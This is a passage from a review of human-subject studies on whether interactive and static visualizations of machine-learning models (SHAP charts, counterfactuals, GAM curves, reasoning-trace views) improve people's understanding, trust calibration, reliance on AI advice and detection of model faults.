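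Bove and colleagues describe their results as the opposite of Cheng's and suggest that the subject matter could be the reason. They argue that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation may please them. This could explain why satisfaction rose, but not why understanding didn't improve. The results are also less opposed than this description implies, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust and perceived understanding, not satisfaction, and perceived understanding did rise with interaction.

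Another experiment by Bove's group, which Kölmel and colleagues summarize, also gives reason to doubt that financial subjects are the obstacle. In a loan scenario, people who could explore several counterfactual explanations instead of one did better on tests of understanding and felt they understood more. However, the experiment varied the amount of information, so it is only a partial test.

A more likely reason is that the controls suited the questions better in the admissions study than in the insurance study. Admissions participants had to say what a change would do, and they could make that change, by itself or with other changes. The insurance statements were mostly about which features affected the customer's price and in which direction, which the basic cards already showed. Few of the statements tested what the extra pages added. Neither study varied the controls and the questions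 separately, so this is a conjecture.

Written background may have helped the insurance participants more than the interactive controls did. The half who saw text on how the model worked and why insurers use each feature averaged 15.5 correct answers, compared with 14.3 for the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

### More control or more information?

People who can change a model's inputs usually see more of its behavior than people with a static chart. In the admissions study, the static black-box interface contained 20 profiles, while participants with the interactive one could create as many as they liked. Better scores might therefore reflect the extra information rather than the exploring. Kölmel and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons for this and designed an experiment to avoid the problem.

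In one study, 64 people without AI expertise received counterfactual explanations of a model that sorted cases into two classes. Everyone could ask for new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. The settings that produced them stayed fixed in one group and varied at random in a second. In the third group, participants chose the settings themselves and could, for example, exclude a feature from the suggested changes or give it more weight.

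Objective understanding and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. People with fixed settings reported the highest perceived understanding, and those who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only control over the settings, since even the group with fixed settings could keep requesting new examples.

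Experiments with ordinary charts have much larger samples, but their evidence is indirect because the charts did not describe a machine-learning model. In *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021) showed participants 100 icons representing a population tested for a disease. Six people in the population had the disease, and 4 of them tested positive, as did 16 of the 94 without it. Participants had to say how many people tested positive (20) and how many of those had the disease (4). The same reasoning gives the share of a bank's approvals that turn out well.

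In the first experiment, with 472 participants, some could use checkboxes to show or hide groups of icons. The checkboxes added no information, but they let participants hide everything irrelevant to the question. Of those with checkboxes, 53% answered correctly, compared with 57% of those with the static chart. The difference was not significant.

Of the people with checkboxes, 57% never used them. Those who did were right 70% of the time, compared with 40% for those who did not. We can't attribute this gap to the checkboxes, because people who were already trying harder may have been more likely to click them.

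The second experiment tested five kinds of interaction on 1,980 new participants, and none significantly improved accuracy. In one version, pointing at a phrase in the text highlighted the matching icons. Among people who did well on a test of spatial ability, accuracy was somewhere between 9 and 30 percentage points lower with this feature than with the static chart. Mosca and colleagues suspect that the feature overloaded them. This finding calls for some caution because the static group came from the first experiment, which had different instructions and higher pay.

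### Judging a model's predictions

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether interacting with an explanation helps people decide whether to accept a model's prediction. They ran three experiments, each with 1,296 online participants. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

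The static explanations colored the features or words that most influenced the model's prediction. With the interactive ones, participants could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Some participants had these controls only during practice, while others also had them while making their decisions.

Half of the 20 test cases were of a kind missing from the model's training data. One model, for example, was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over and then tested on younger ones. Models tend to make more mistakes on such cases, and people might notice when a pattern no longer applies. Liu and colleagues hoped that interactive explanations would help them do so.

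Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any of the three experiments, on either familiar or unfamiliar cases. They also did not reduce how often people agreed with the model's wrong predictions. Participants in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. But in both experiments about defendants, those who had the interactive controls while deciding were more likely to call the help useful.

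Pilot sessions with 15 people suggest one reason. Some participants hardly used the controls, and others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues therefore added a video demonstrating the controls and a reminder to use them before the main experiments, so missing instructions are unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

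The controls may also have drawn attention to the wrong features. In one of the experiments about defendants, people who used interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the main influences on their decisions. In the other, they were more likely to name age and type of offense, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the best predictors. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction could reinforce existing biases. However, this analysis was exploratory, and race was among the stronger predictors in the first experiment's dataset.

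In a smaller study, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tracked what happened after each use of the controls. They asked 18 people, who were experts in machine learning but not in birds, to accept or reject a model's identification of the bird species in a photograph. The participants made 1,400 decisions in total, and the model was right in half of the photographs.

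In the static version, participants saw five similar training photographs with the matching parts marked. In the dynamic version, they could also choose which parts of the new photograph the model should use and see the resulting prediction. For instance, if the model had confused two red birds because it used only the body, a participant could make it use the beak as well.

Participants made the right decision in 72.68% of cases with static explanations and 73.57% with dynamic ones, a difference that was not significant. Overreliance, the share of the model's errors that people missed, was about 40% with static explanations and 41% with dynamic ones.

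Participants' judgments depended on whether the prediction changed after they intervened. They accepted a correct prediction 91% of the time when it stayed the same, but only 75% of the time when it changed to a wrong one. When a wrong prediction stayed the same, they rejected it just 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They seem to have taken a stable prediction as a sign that the model was right, but a model can make the same mistake however a user directs it.

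Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. The birds were large and centered, so the model was usually using suitable parts already, and the model was often too weak to identify the right species even with users' changes. When a user's changes did lead it to the right species, participants rejected the original wrong prediction 65% of the time. Interaction might therefore help more with cluttered photographs or a better model, but this study did not test either.

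### Finding the relevant part of an explanation

Simpler controls can make a crowded explanation easier to read. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people try mock-up explanations of a bird-identification model. These included heatmaps over a photograph and bar charts of features such as wing color. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones. One had sliders for hiding the less important parts, another showed labels when the user pointed at part of the bird, and the third had menus that let the user edit the bird and watch the explanation and prediction change.

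Participants found it easiest to connect the image with named parts of the bird when they had the pop-up labels. They also preferred the labels to both the static version and the editing menus. Half of them said the sliders made an explanation less overwhelming. The labels and sliders changed how much people saw but not the content of the explanation.

Editing was harder because the six menus had two options each, making 64 possible birds, and one edit could alter several parts of the explanation at once. Half of the participants found this overwhelming. Most coped by making one edit, undoing it and then trying another, a way to isolate the effect of each change.

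The editing menus still helped some people interpret the static bar charts, which crossed out features absent from the photograph. These charts confused sixteen participants, six of whom reached a more accurate reading by changing the bird and watching the bars. But ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions.

People may also need help finding what matters in long texts. Some language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and these traces are often very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to divide such traces into phases, such as a first attempt and later checks, and to summarize each one. One view showed the phases as blocks and another showed them as a timeline. In both, people could click on a phase to see more detail, down to the original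 wording.

Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text, each for a different problem. The problems tested arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension. The scores below for summaries, estimates, ease and workload are medians.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of the trace spent on checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
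| People who found the step where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease (1–7, higher is easier) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| People who judged the model's answer correctly (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Comprehension improved on some measures. The largest gain was in identifying the share of the trace spent on checking, but this is the least informative result because both views displayed that number and participants only had to read it off. The improvement in summaries is more interesting, though Felder and colleagues do not report a significant difference. Participants did worse with the timeline than with raw text at finding the step where the model became confident.

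People found the work significantly easier with the timeline than with raw text, and reported significantly less workload with the blocks. The time they took did not differ significantly. All but one participant preferred one of the two views to the raw text.

The results for trust are inconclusive. Participants' confidence was high with all three formats, and they rated the model's logic similarly across them. Seeing the model repeatedly check its work made some participants more doubtful, while others felt more confident because they could follow the steps. The problems were easy, and nearly everyone judged the answers correctly with raw text, which left little room for another format to improve those judgments.

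The study also can't separate the effect of interaction from that of the headings and summaries that came with it. One participant compared the raw text to a book without chapters, and static text with the same headings and summaries might have helped as much. A clearer reasoning trace may still misdescribe how the model computed its answer, and Felder and colleagues did not test whether the traces were accurate in this sense.

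Interaction helped people predict how a model responds to a change and find the relevant part of a long or crowded explanation. It did not help them reason about data already in view or judge whether a prediction was right. For example, a loan officer can use the model to see how working 42 hours a week would change an applicant's score. But if the model is wrong about the applicant, every what-if result will come from the same faulty rules. To notice the error, the officer needs information from elsewhere, such as the applicant's real circumstances or the model's record on similar cases.

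## Do visualizations lead people to trust a model when they should?

Model visualizations can change how much people trust a model, but only some help people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Participants looked at charts of a model in the studies of what people say about their trust, but much of the evidence on what people do is indirect because it comes from experiments with highlighted text, written arguments or mazes.

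More trust in a model is good only if the model deserves it. Suppose a bank's model rejects women it would have approved if they were men. A chart that makes staff trust this model more also makes it less likely that anyone will object.

### Charts of an unfair loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested how people's trust changes when the model behind a chart is biased. The researchers recruited 818 people online, about three-quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. The model recommended whether to approve a loan based on a person's age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. The researchers trained it on census records in which 31% of the men but only 11% of the women qualified for a loan. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

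Every participant saw the same seven cases. Three were men, three were women, and one was a pair, a man and a woman whose features were identical except for sex. The model approved only one person in the pair.

In the first part of the study, 438 participants each saw these cases in one of six existing displays. Two of these were SHAP's waterfall and force plots. LIME's display combined bars for the features with a bar for the predicted probability and a colored table. ELI5 listed the contributions in a table with colored rows. Ceteris-paribus profiles showed what-if curves for a single applicant, and Anchors gave if-then rules with examples. The researchers used the same contribution values throughout, so differences between SHAP's and LIME's calculations could not affect the results.

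For each case, participants answered questions with right answers, such as which feature had the most predictive power. They also rated their trust, for example in the model's decisions about loans for themselves and others, and answered yes-or-no questions about bias, such as whether the model was fair. The scores below are average totals over all cases, so they are useful only for comparing displays within a column.

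| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants understood much more with the four displays that show each feature's contribution directly than with the two that leave people to infer it. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions, because ceteris-paribus profiles are not designed to rank features by importance, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge. The force plot did almost as well as the waterfall plot here, but clearly worse in the experiments by Collaris and colleagues, which included harder questions about combining contributions.

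People were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between perceived and objective understanding was 0.33, so people's ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in their scores.

The correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. Kaufman and colleagues tested whether perceived bias could explain this. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. After the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had almost no link with trust (0.05 points, not significant).

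This analysis fits the idea that people understood the model, noticed its bias and therefore trusted it less. But it can't establish that order, because someone who disliked the model for another reason might have called it both unfair and untrustworthy. People also understood the model slightly better with the waterfall plot than with the force plot but perceived less bias, so comprehension was not the only influence on perceived bias.

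### Three experiments on the causes

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments, mostly with new participants, in which they changed the display or the model and measured the effects. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
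|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit values to the what-if curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Make the display more complex, with the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Showing explicit values when people pointed at a curve made the unfair model much easier to understand, and people saw more bias in it and trusted it less.

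To test the effect of fairness, the researchers built a new display from the parts of existing ones that had helped comprehension. One group used it to examine the unfair model. Another group examined a model constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. This constraint lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%. People saw less bias in the fairer model and trusted it more.

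The experiment on complexity used two versions of this new display. One added what-if curves that appeared when people pointed at a feature, and the other left out the axes to make the chart simpler. Both showed the same unfair model, but people who used the more complex version saw less bias in it and reported more trust.

This study does not show that understanding a model lowers trust in general. The unfair model approved men about 17 times as often as women, which is a good reason not to trust it with loan decisions. People who saw the fairer model in the same display understood it almost as well and trusted it more.

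However, Kaufman and colleagues never varied how understandable the display was while keeping the model fair, so their results don't show whether a clearer chart would raise trust in a fair model. In the admissions study by Cheng and colleagues, people who understood the algorithm better did not trust it significantly more or less.

The trust score also combined several judgments, including whether the model was accurate. Unfairness is a reason to object to a model's decisions, but an unfair model can still be accurate, and here the unfair model was slightly more accurate than the fairer one. Some participants called the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

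Trust was more strongly linked to self-interest than to any change in the display. People trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan or rightly refuse them one (a standardized difference of 1.26). They also saw less bias in those cases. This is a correlation, but it suggests people may overlook unfairness in a model whose decisions suit them.

The experiment on complexity is the most troubling of the three because a bank could make its staff trust an unfair model more by redesigning the chart, and a comprehension test would barely detect the change. The effect was small, though, and the two versions differed in several ways, so we can't tell which design feature caused it. A designer who wants people to notice bias could also use the finding to argue for a simpler display.

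These trust scores are all self-reported, and people who suspect bias do not necessarily make better decisions. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* summarizes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI's recommendations when the explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted task-relevant features, but those overrides were no more accurate.

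### Following advice on the right cases

Some visual explanations improve people's decisions about when to follow a model. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 33 employees of a US research laboratory decide whether to accept a model's identification of leaf species, which few people can name unaided. The model was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each round, and participants learned after each decision whether the model had been right.

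The explanations showed similar leaves from the training data, some from the species the model had named and others from different species. Participants saw photographs in half of the rounds and rose charts in the other half. A rose chart is circular, with a petal for each feature the model used, such as how elongated the leaf was. For comparison, some rounds gave the model's recommendation without examples.

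Yang and colleagues measured "appropriate trust" by the share of good decisions, in which a person followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice, so it is a measure of reliance rather than attitude. Every form of explanation raised this share and reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The effects on appropriate trust were typically large (0.84 in one comparison). Photographs worked much better than rose charts, and participants who saw photographs made almost no bad decisions. Only photographs clearly reduced how often people rejected correct advice.

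The rose charts showed how the model worked more closely than the photographs did, because they displayed the features it used. The photographs contained other visual details and let people compare the leaf with examples themselves. Participants may therefore have become better at identifying leaves without learning much about the model. Yang and colleagues say that their participants could not have understood how the model worked, yet made good decisions about when to follow it.

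Participants rated a simple grid the easiest layout to understand, but when the leaves appeared as rose charts, they made better decisions with a tree that linked similar leaves.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that a different type of explanation made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They noted that most earlier experiments had used an AI much more accurate than the participants, so people could improve their results even by agreeing with it blindly. In one, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51% accuracy alone and about 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%.

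Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people were. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, a simple display of feature attributions. For the logic questions, it was a written argument. The review tasks therefore come close to testing model visualization, while the logic questions provide only indirect evidence about it.

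In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But explanations didn't significantly improve performance over showing only how confident the AI was. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects nearly canceled out.

When the AI was unsure, the researchers also tried to make people more skeptical by having the explanation present evidence for the second most likely answer as well as the first. There were signs that this moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their final decisions.

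Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that trusting the AI too much explains little of what went wrong for Bansal's participants. Their method separates losses caused by following advice too often from losses caused by following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 20 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 12 and the person is right on the other 8, so someone who always followed the AI would get 12 right. An ideal judge would follow the AI on exactly those 12 cases and get all 20 right. Now suppose the person follows the AI on 13 cases, which is one too many. The person could still get 19 right by choosing the best 13 cases to follow it on. Instead, the person follows the AI on 10 cases where it is right and 3 where it is wrong, and gets only 15 right. Of the five mistakes, one comes from following the AI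 too often and four come from following it on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to the logic questions in Bansal's experiment. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong cases lowered it far more, and none of the explanations significantly reduced either loss. The ideal judge in the main analysis is unrealistically good because it effectively knows how each case turned out, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. These participants therefore needed information that distinguished the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and a general warning to trust it less would have helped them very little.

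### Making an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer. In its main example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but if the AI draws its proposed path, a person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

A SHAP chart doesn't allow this sort of check, because it doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. If the bars match what a loan officer expects, they may reassure the officer about a wrong prediction. If the bars look strange, the prediction may still be right, so the officer has to assess the applicant from scratch.

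Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation in only five of these tasks, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. People also achieved it in three of the other 24 tasks, but they did so even without explanations, when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence. Feature attributions were the most common type of explanation in the table, but none of the five tasks that allowed checking used them.

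The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were sorting experiments whose results were already public. The evidence would be stronger if they had classified the explanations first and then predicted the results. Yang's leaf study, which is not in their table, fits their argument well. People could check a leaf against photographs of each species much more easily than against the unlabeled petals of a rose chart.

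People can't check some predictions at the time of the decision, even with an explanation. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. The usual measure of overreliance would count following the advice as appropriate for one borrower and as a mistake for the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed the AI when it was more likely than the person to be right. By that standard, some of what researchers measure as overreliance in forecasting tasks is reasonable reliance on advice that turned out to be wrong.

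An explanation can still reveal a serious flaw in the model. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Kaufman's charts similarly helped people by showing that the model used an applicant's sex. A flaw like this is a reason to question the whole model, but it doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total, using some participants' data in more than one study. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the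 path in its explanation went through a wall.

Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, and people's decisions became more accurate.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The directions contained the same information but took more work to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

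People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents per maze than when it earned one cent. In the final study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about model visualizations, because a path through a maze contains everything a person needs to check the answer, whereas SHAP and similar explanations, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, do not necessarily indicate whether a prediction is true. They suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that Bansal's explanations failed because people could easily judge the reviews unaided and the arguments about logic questions took too much effort to follow.

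The two accounts are compatible. If both are right, paying loan officers more to be accurate might make them study the SHAP chart more closely, but it wouldn't give them the facts they need for a check.

### Learning from feedback

An explanation that doesn't let people check a single answer could still help them learn, over many cases, when the model tends to be wrong. Suppose a loan officer finds out after each decision whether the model was right. The officer might notice that the model is often wrong when occupation has the longest bar, and become more careful with such cases. Without this feedback, the officer couldn't discover the pattern.

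*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, covering 370 comparisons from 74 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 on a standardized scale similar to Cohen's d. Working together helped when people were more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate. Explanations made no clear difference overall.

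The same researchers found a similar pattern for newer, generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and summarize 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Improvements over people working alone were larger when people had explanations, but blind agreement with a more accurate AI could have produced the same result.

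Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they worked. When people received both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30, though the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. When people received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse by an estimated 0.31 (plausible range −0.48 to −0.11). In studies without explanations, feedback was not clearly related to the results.

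This is an association across studies. None of the 74 experiments varied whether participants received feedback, so studies with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time. But only four of the ten studies with feedback also tested explanations. Two of these were Yang's, where people could use the photographs to check the model's answers, and Bansal's, where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Either feature could explain a good result even if feedback had no effect.

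Bansal's experiment also shows that explanations may not help even when people get feedback. Its participants learned the correct answers as they went along, but adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not help them.

Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly, and note that feedback is less useful when it is delayed or unreliable. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and will usually never learn whether a declined applicant would have.

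## Do visualizations help people find a model's errors?

Visualizations sometimes help people find a model's errors, mainly when people already know what kind of fault to look for or can test a suspicion on further cases. People who only look over charts of a model often miss serious faults or invent reasons for them. Most of the evidence is direct, because individuals examined displays of a model. But researchers evaluated several of the tools only through interviews, and one important experiment measured how well people understood a model, not whether they found its errors.

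### Three kinds of error

Suppose the bank's records lack the ages of some past applicants who repaid, and a program fills the gaps with 38, the average age. A model trained on these records will treat being 38 as a strong sign that someone will repay. This fault gives people three different things to look for. A loan officer needs to know whether the prediction for a particular applicant is wrong. An analyst wants to know which kinds of applicants the model often gets wrong. An engineer wants to find the false ages in the data.

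A what-if curve for age would have a sharp spike at 38, which could help the engineer find the false ages. The loan officer could not tell from the curve whether a particular 38-year-old will default, since many 38-year-olds repay. A SHAP chart for that applicant would show a long bar for age, which might look reasonable. A dashboard that sorted the model's mistakes by age would show the analyst that the model approves too many 38-year-olds who default, but not why.

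### Planted faults in an income model

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists could find faults like the false ages. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a task for 11 participants. The task used US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

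Five participants used SHAP charts. The other six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a curve can show exactly how a feature such as age affects the prediction. Participants explored the data, the model and the charts in a programming notebook and answered questions about them. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if an answer mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

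| Problem | Form it took in the task | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The age 38 replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Changes over time | A model trained on 1994 data might not work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate categories | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two features held the same information about education | 3 |
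| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A question asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 |

Participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average, but this figure overstates how much the charts helped. People can suspect without a chart that data from 1994 is out of date, or that 20 cases are too few to show how to improve a model, and these two problems account for 18 of the 29 detections. The other four problems were faults in the data itself, and participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

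Participants could also tell from the questions where to look. One question was about the relationship between age and income, yet seven of the 11 participants raised no doubts about the spike at age 38. To find the fault, they had to recognize that a spike at one age could come from filled-in values.

Some people noticed the spike and explained it away. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran statistical tests on the data, found that the results matched the SHAP chart, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the tests used the same false ages as the model, so the match didn't show that the data was correct. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

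The task had no comparison group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts helped or hindered the search. It does show that data scientists can miss common faults even with suitable charts in front of them.

In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine-learning experience saw charts of the same models. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, about two-thirds of people gave the model a favorable deployment rating.

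Participants here also came up with explanations for what the charts showed. One accepted that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. But only 5.6% accurately described the axis showing each feature's contribution to a single prediction, and only 1.9% accurately described the corresponding axis in the charts of the whole model.

People who read the charts more accurately, and those with more machine-learning experience, gave the model lower deployment ratings. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and they had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled. A reader who knows what a chart should look like is more likely to notice when something is wrong.

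### Easy charts and quick answers

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this behavior based on bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and attention. People often satisfice, meaning they stop at the first answer that seems good enough. A clear chart may give them such an answer before they have looked for a better one.

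To test this, the researchers asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the income data and a model trained on it. The questions included which feature to remove and why the model had misclassified a particular person. One group had a programming notebook without ready-made explanations, so they had to find or write code for any charts they wanted. The other groups had GAM charts, SHAP charts or one of two interactive dashboards. Everyone could ask for a hint on each question.

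| Setup | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook without ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Interactive dashboard for the GAM | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Interactive dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People without ready-made explanations got significantly more answers right than any other group, but spent four to six times as long on the questions. Interactive dashboards took more effort than static charts but did not lead to better answers, and some participants found them stressful or burdensome.

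The questions may make charts seem more harmful than they are. Each question included a wrong answer that would look right to someone who glanced at the relevant chart, and people without the chart were less exposed to it. The notebook group also used about twice as many hints as the people with static charts, and at least one of those hints contained a chart that the others already had. But people with the interactive dashboards used as many hints as the notebook group and still did worse, so hints alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

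The experiment gives only indirect evidence about finding errors. The data contained two of the faults from the 2020 study, the false ages and the redundant education features, but participants only rated how likely such errors were. People who answered more questions correctly tended to rate such errors as more likely (a correlation of 0.30).

Kaur and colleagues suggest that tools should require moderate effort. Designers could combine charts with writing code, help people form questions to explore, and draw attention to uncertainty or possible flaws. For example, a tool could have the bank's engineer state how age ought to affect the approval score before it displays the curve. A spike at 38 would then contradict an expectation the engineer had already stated. The researchers did not test such a design.

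In the same study, people who were less confident in their answers tended to get more of them right, while those who rated their tool as easier to use put in less effort. The interactive dashboards were hard to use, but people who had them did no better than those with static charts, so these correlations don't mean that designers should make tools harder to use. People have to put the extra effort into examining the model rather than operating the tool.

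### Faults that nobody has mentioned

The false ages in the income data are at least visible in a curve. A model can also rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, if a hospital's tag appears only on X-rays of young children, a model meant to estimate age from bones may learn to use the tag instead.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people could detect when a model relied on a spurious signal. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a spurious signal that the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious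 signals.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. A heatmap showed which parts of a picture mattered most. A concept chart showed how strongly the model's output depended on named concepts, such as stripes. The third kind showed the training images that had most influenced a prediction. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

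| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept chart | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4. The explanations made people more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the model. People who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the faulty one. Only people who had both a warning and a concept chart clearly rejected the faulty model.

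The concept chart probably worked because it listed the suspicious signal by name and showed how much the model depended on it. But somebody has to think of a concept before the chart can include it. A heatmap doesn't require anyone to choose concepts in advance, but it can highlight a hospital tag only in a picture that contains one. In computer tests, Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps often highlighted the tag when the model was not relying on it, and were poor at revealing a blurred background. A person using heatmaps could therefore miss a real fault or reject a sound model.

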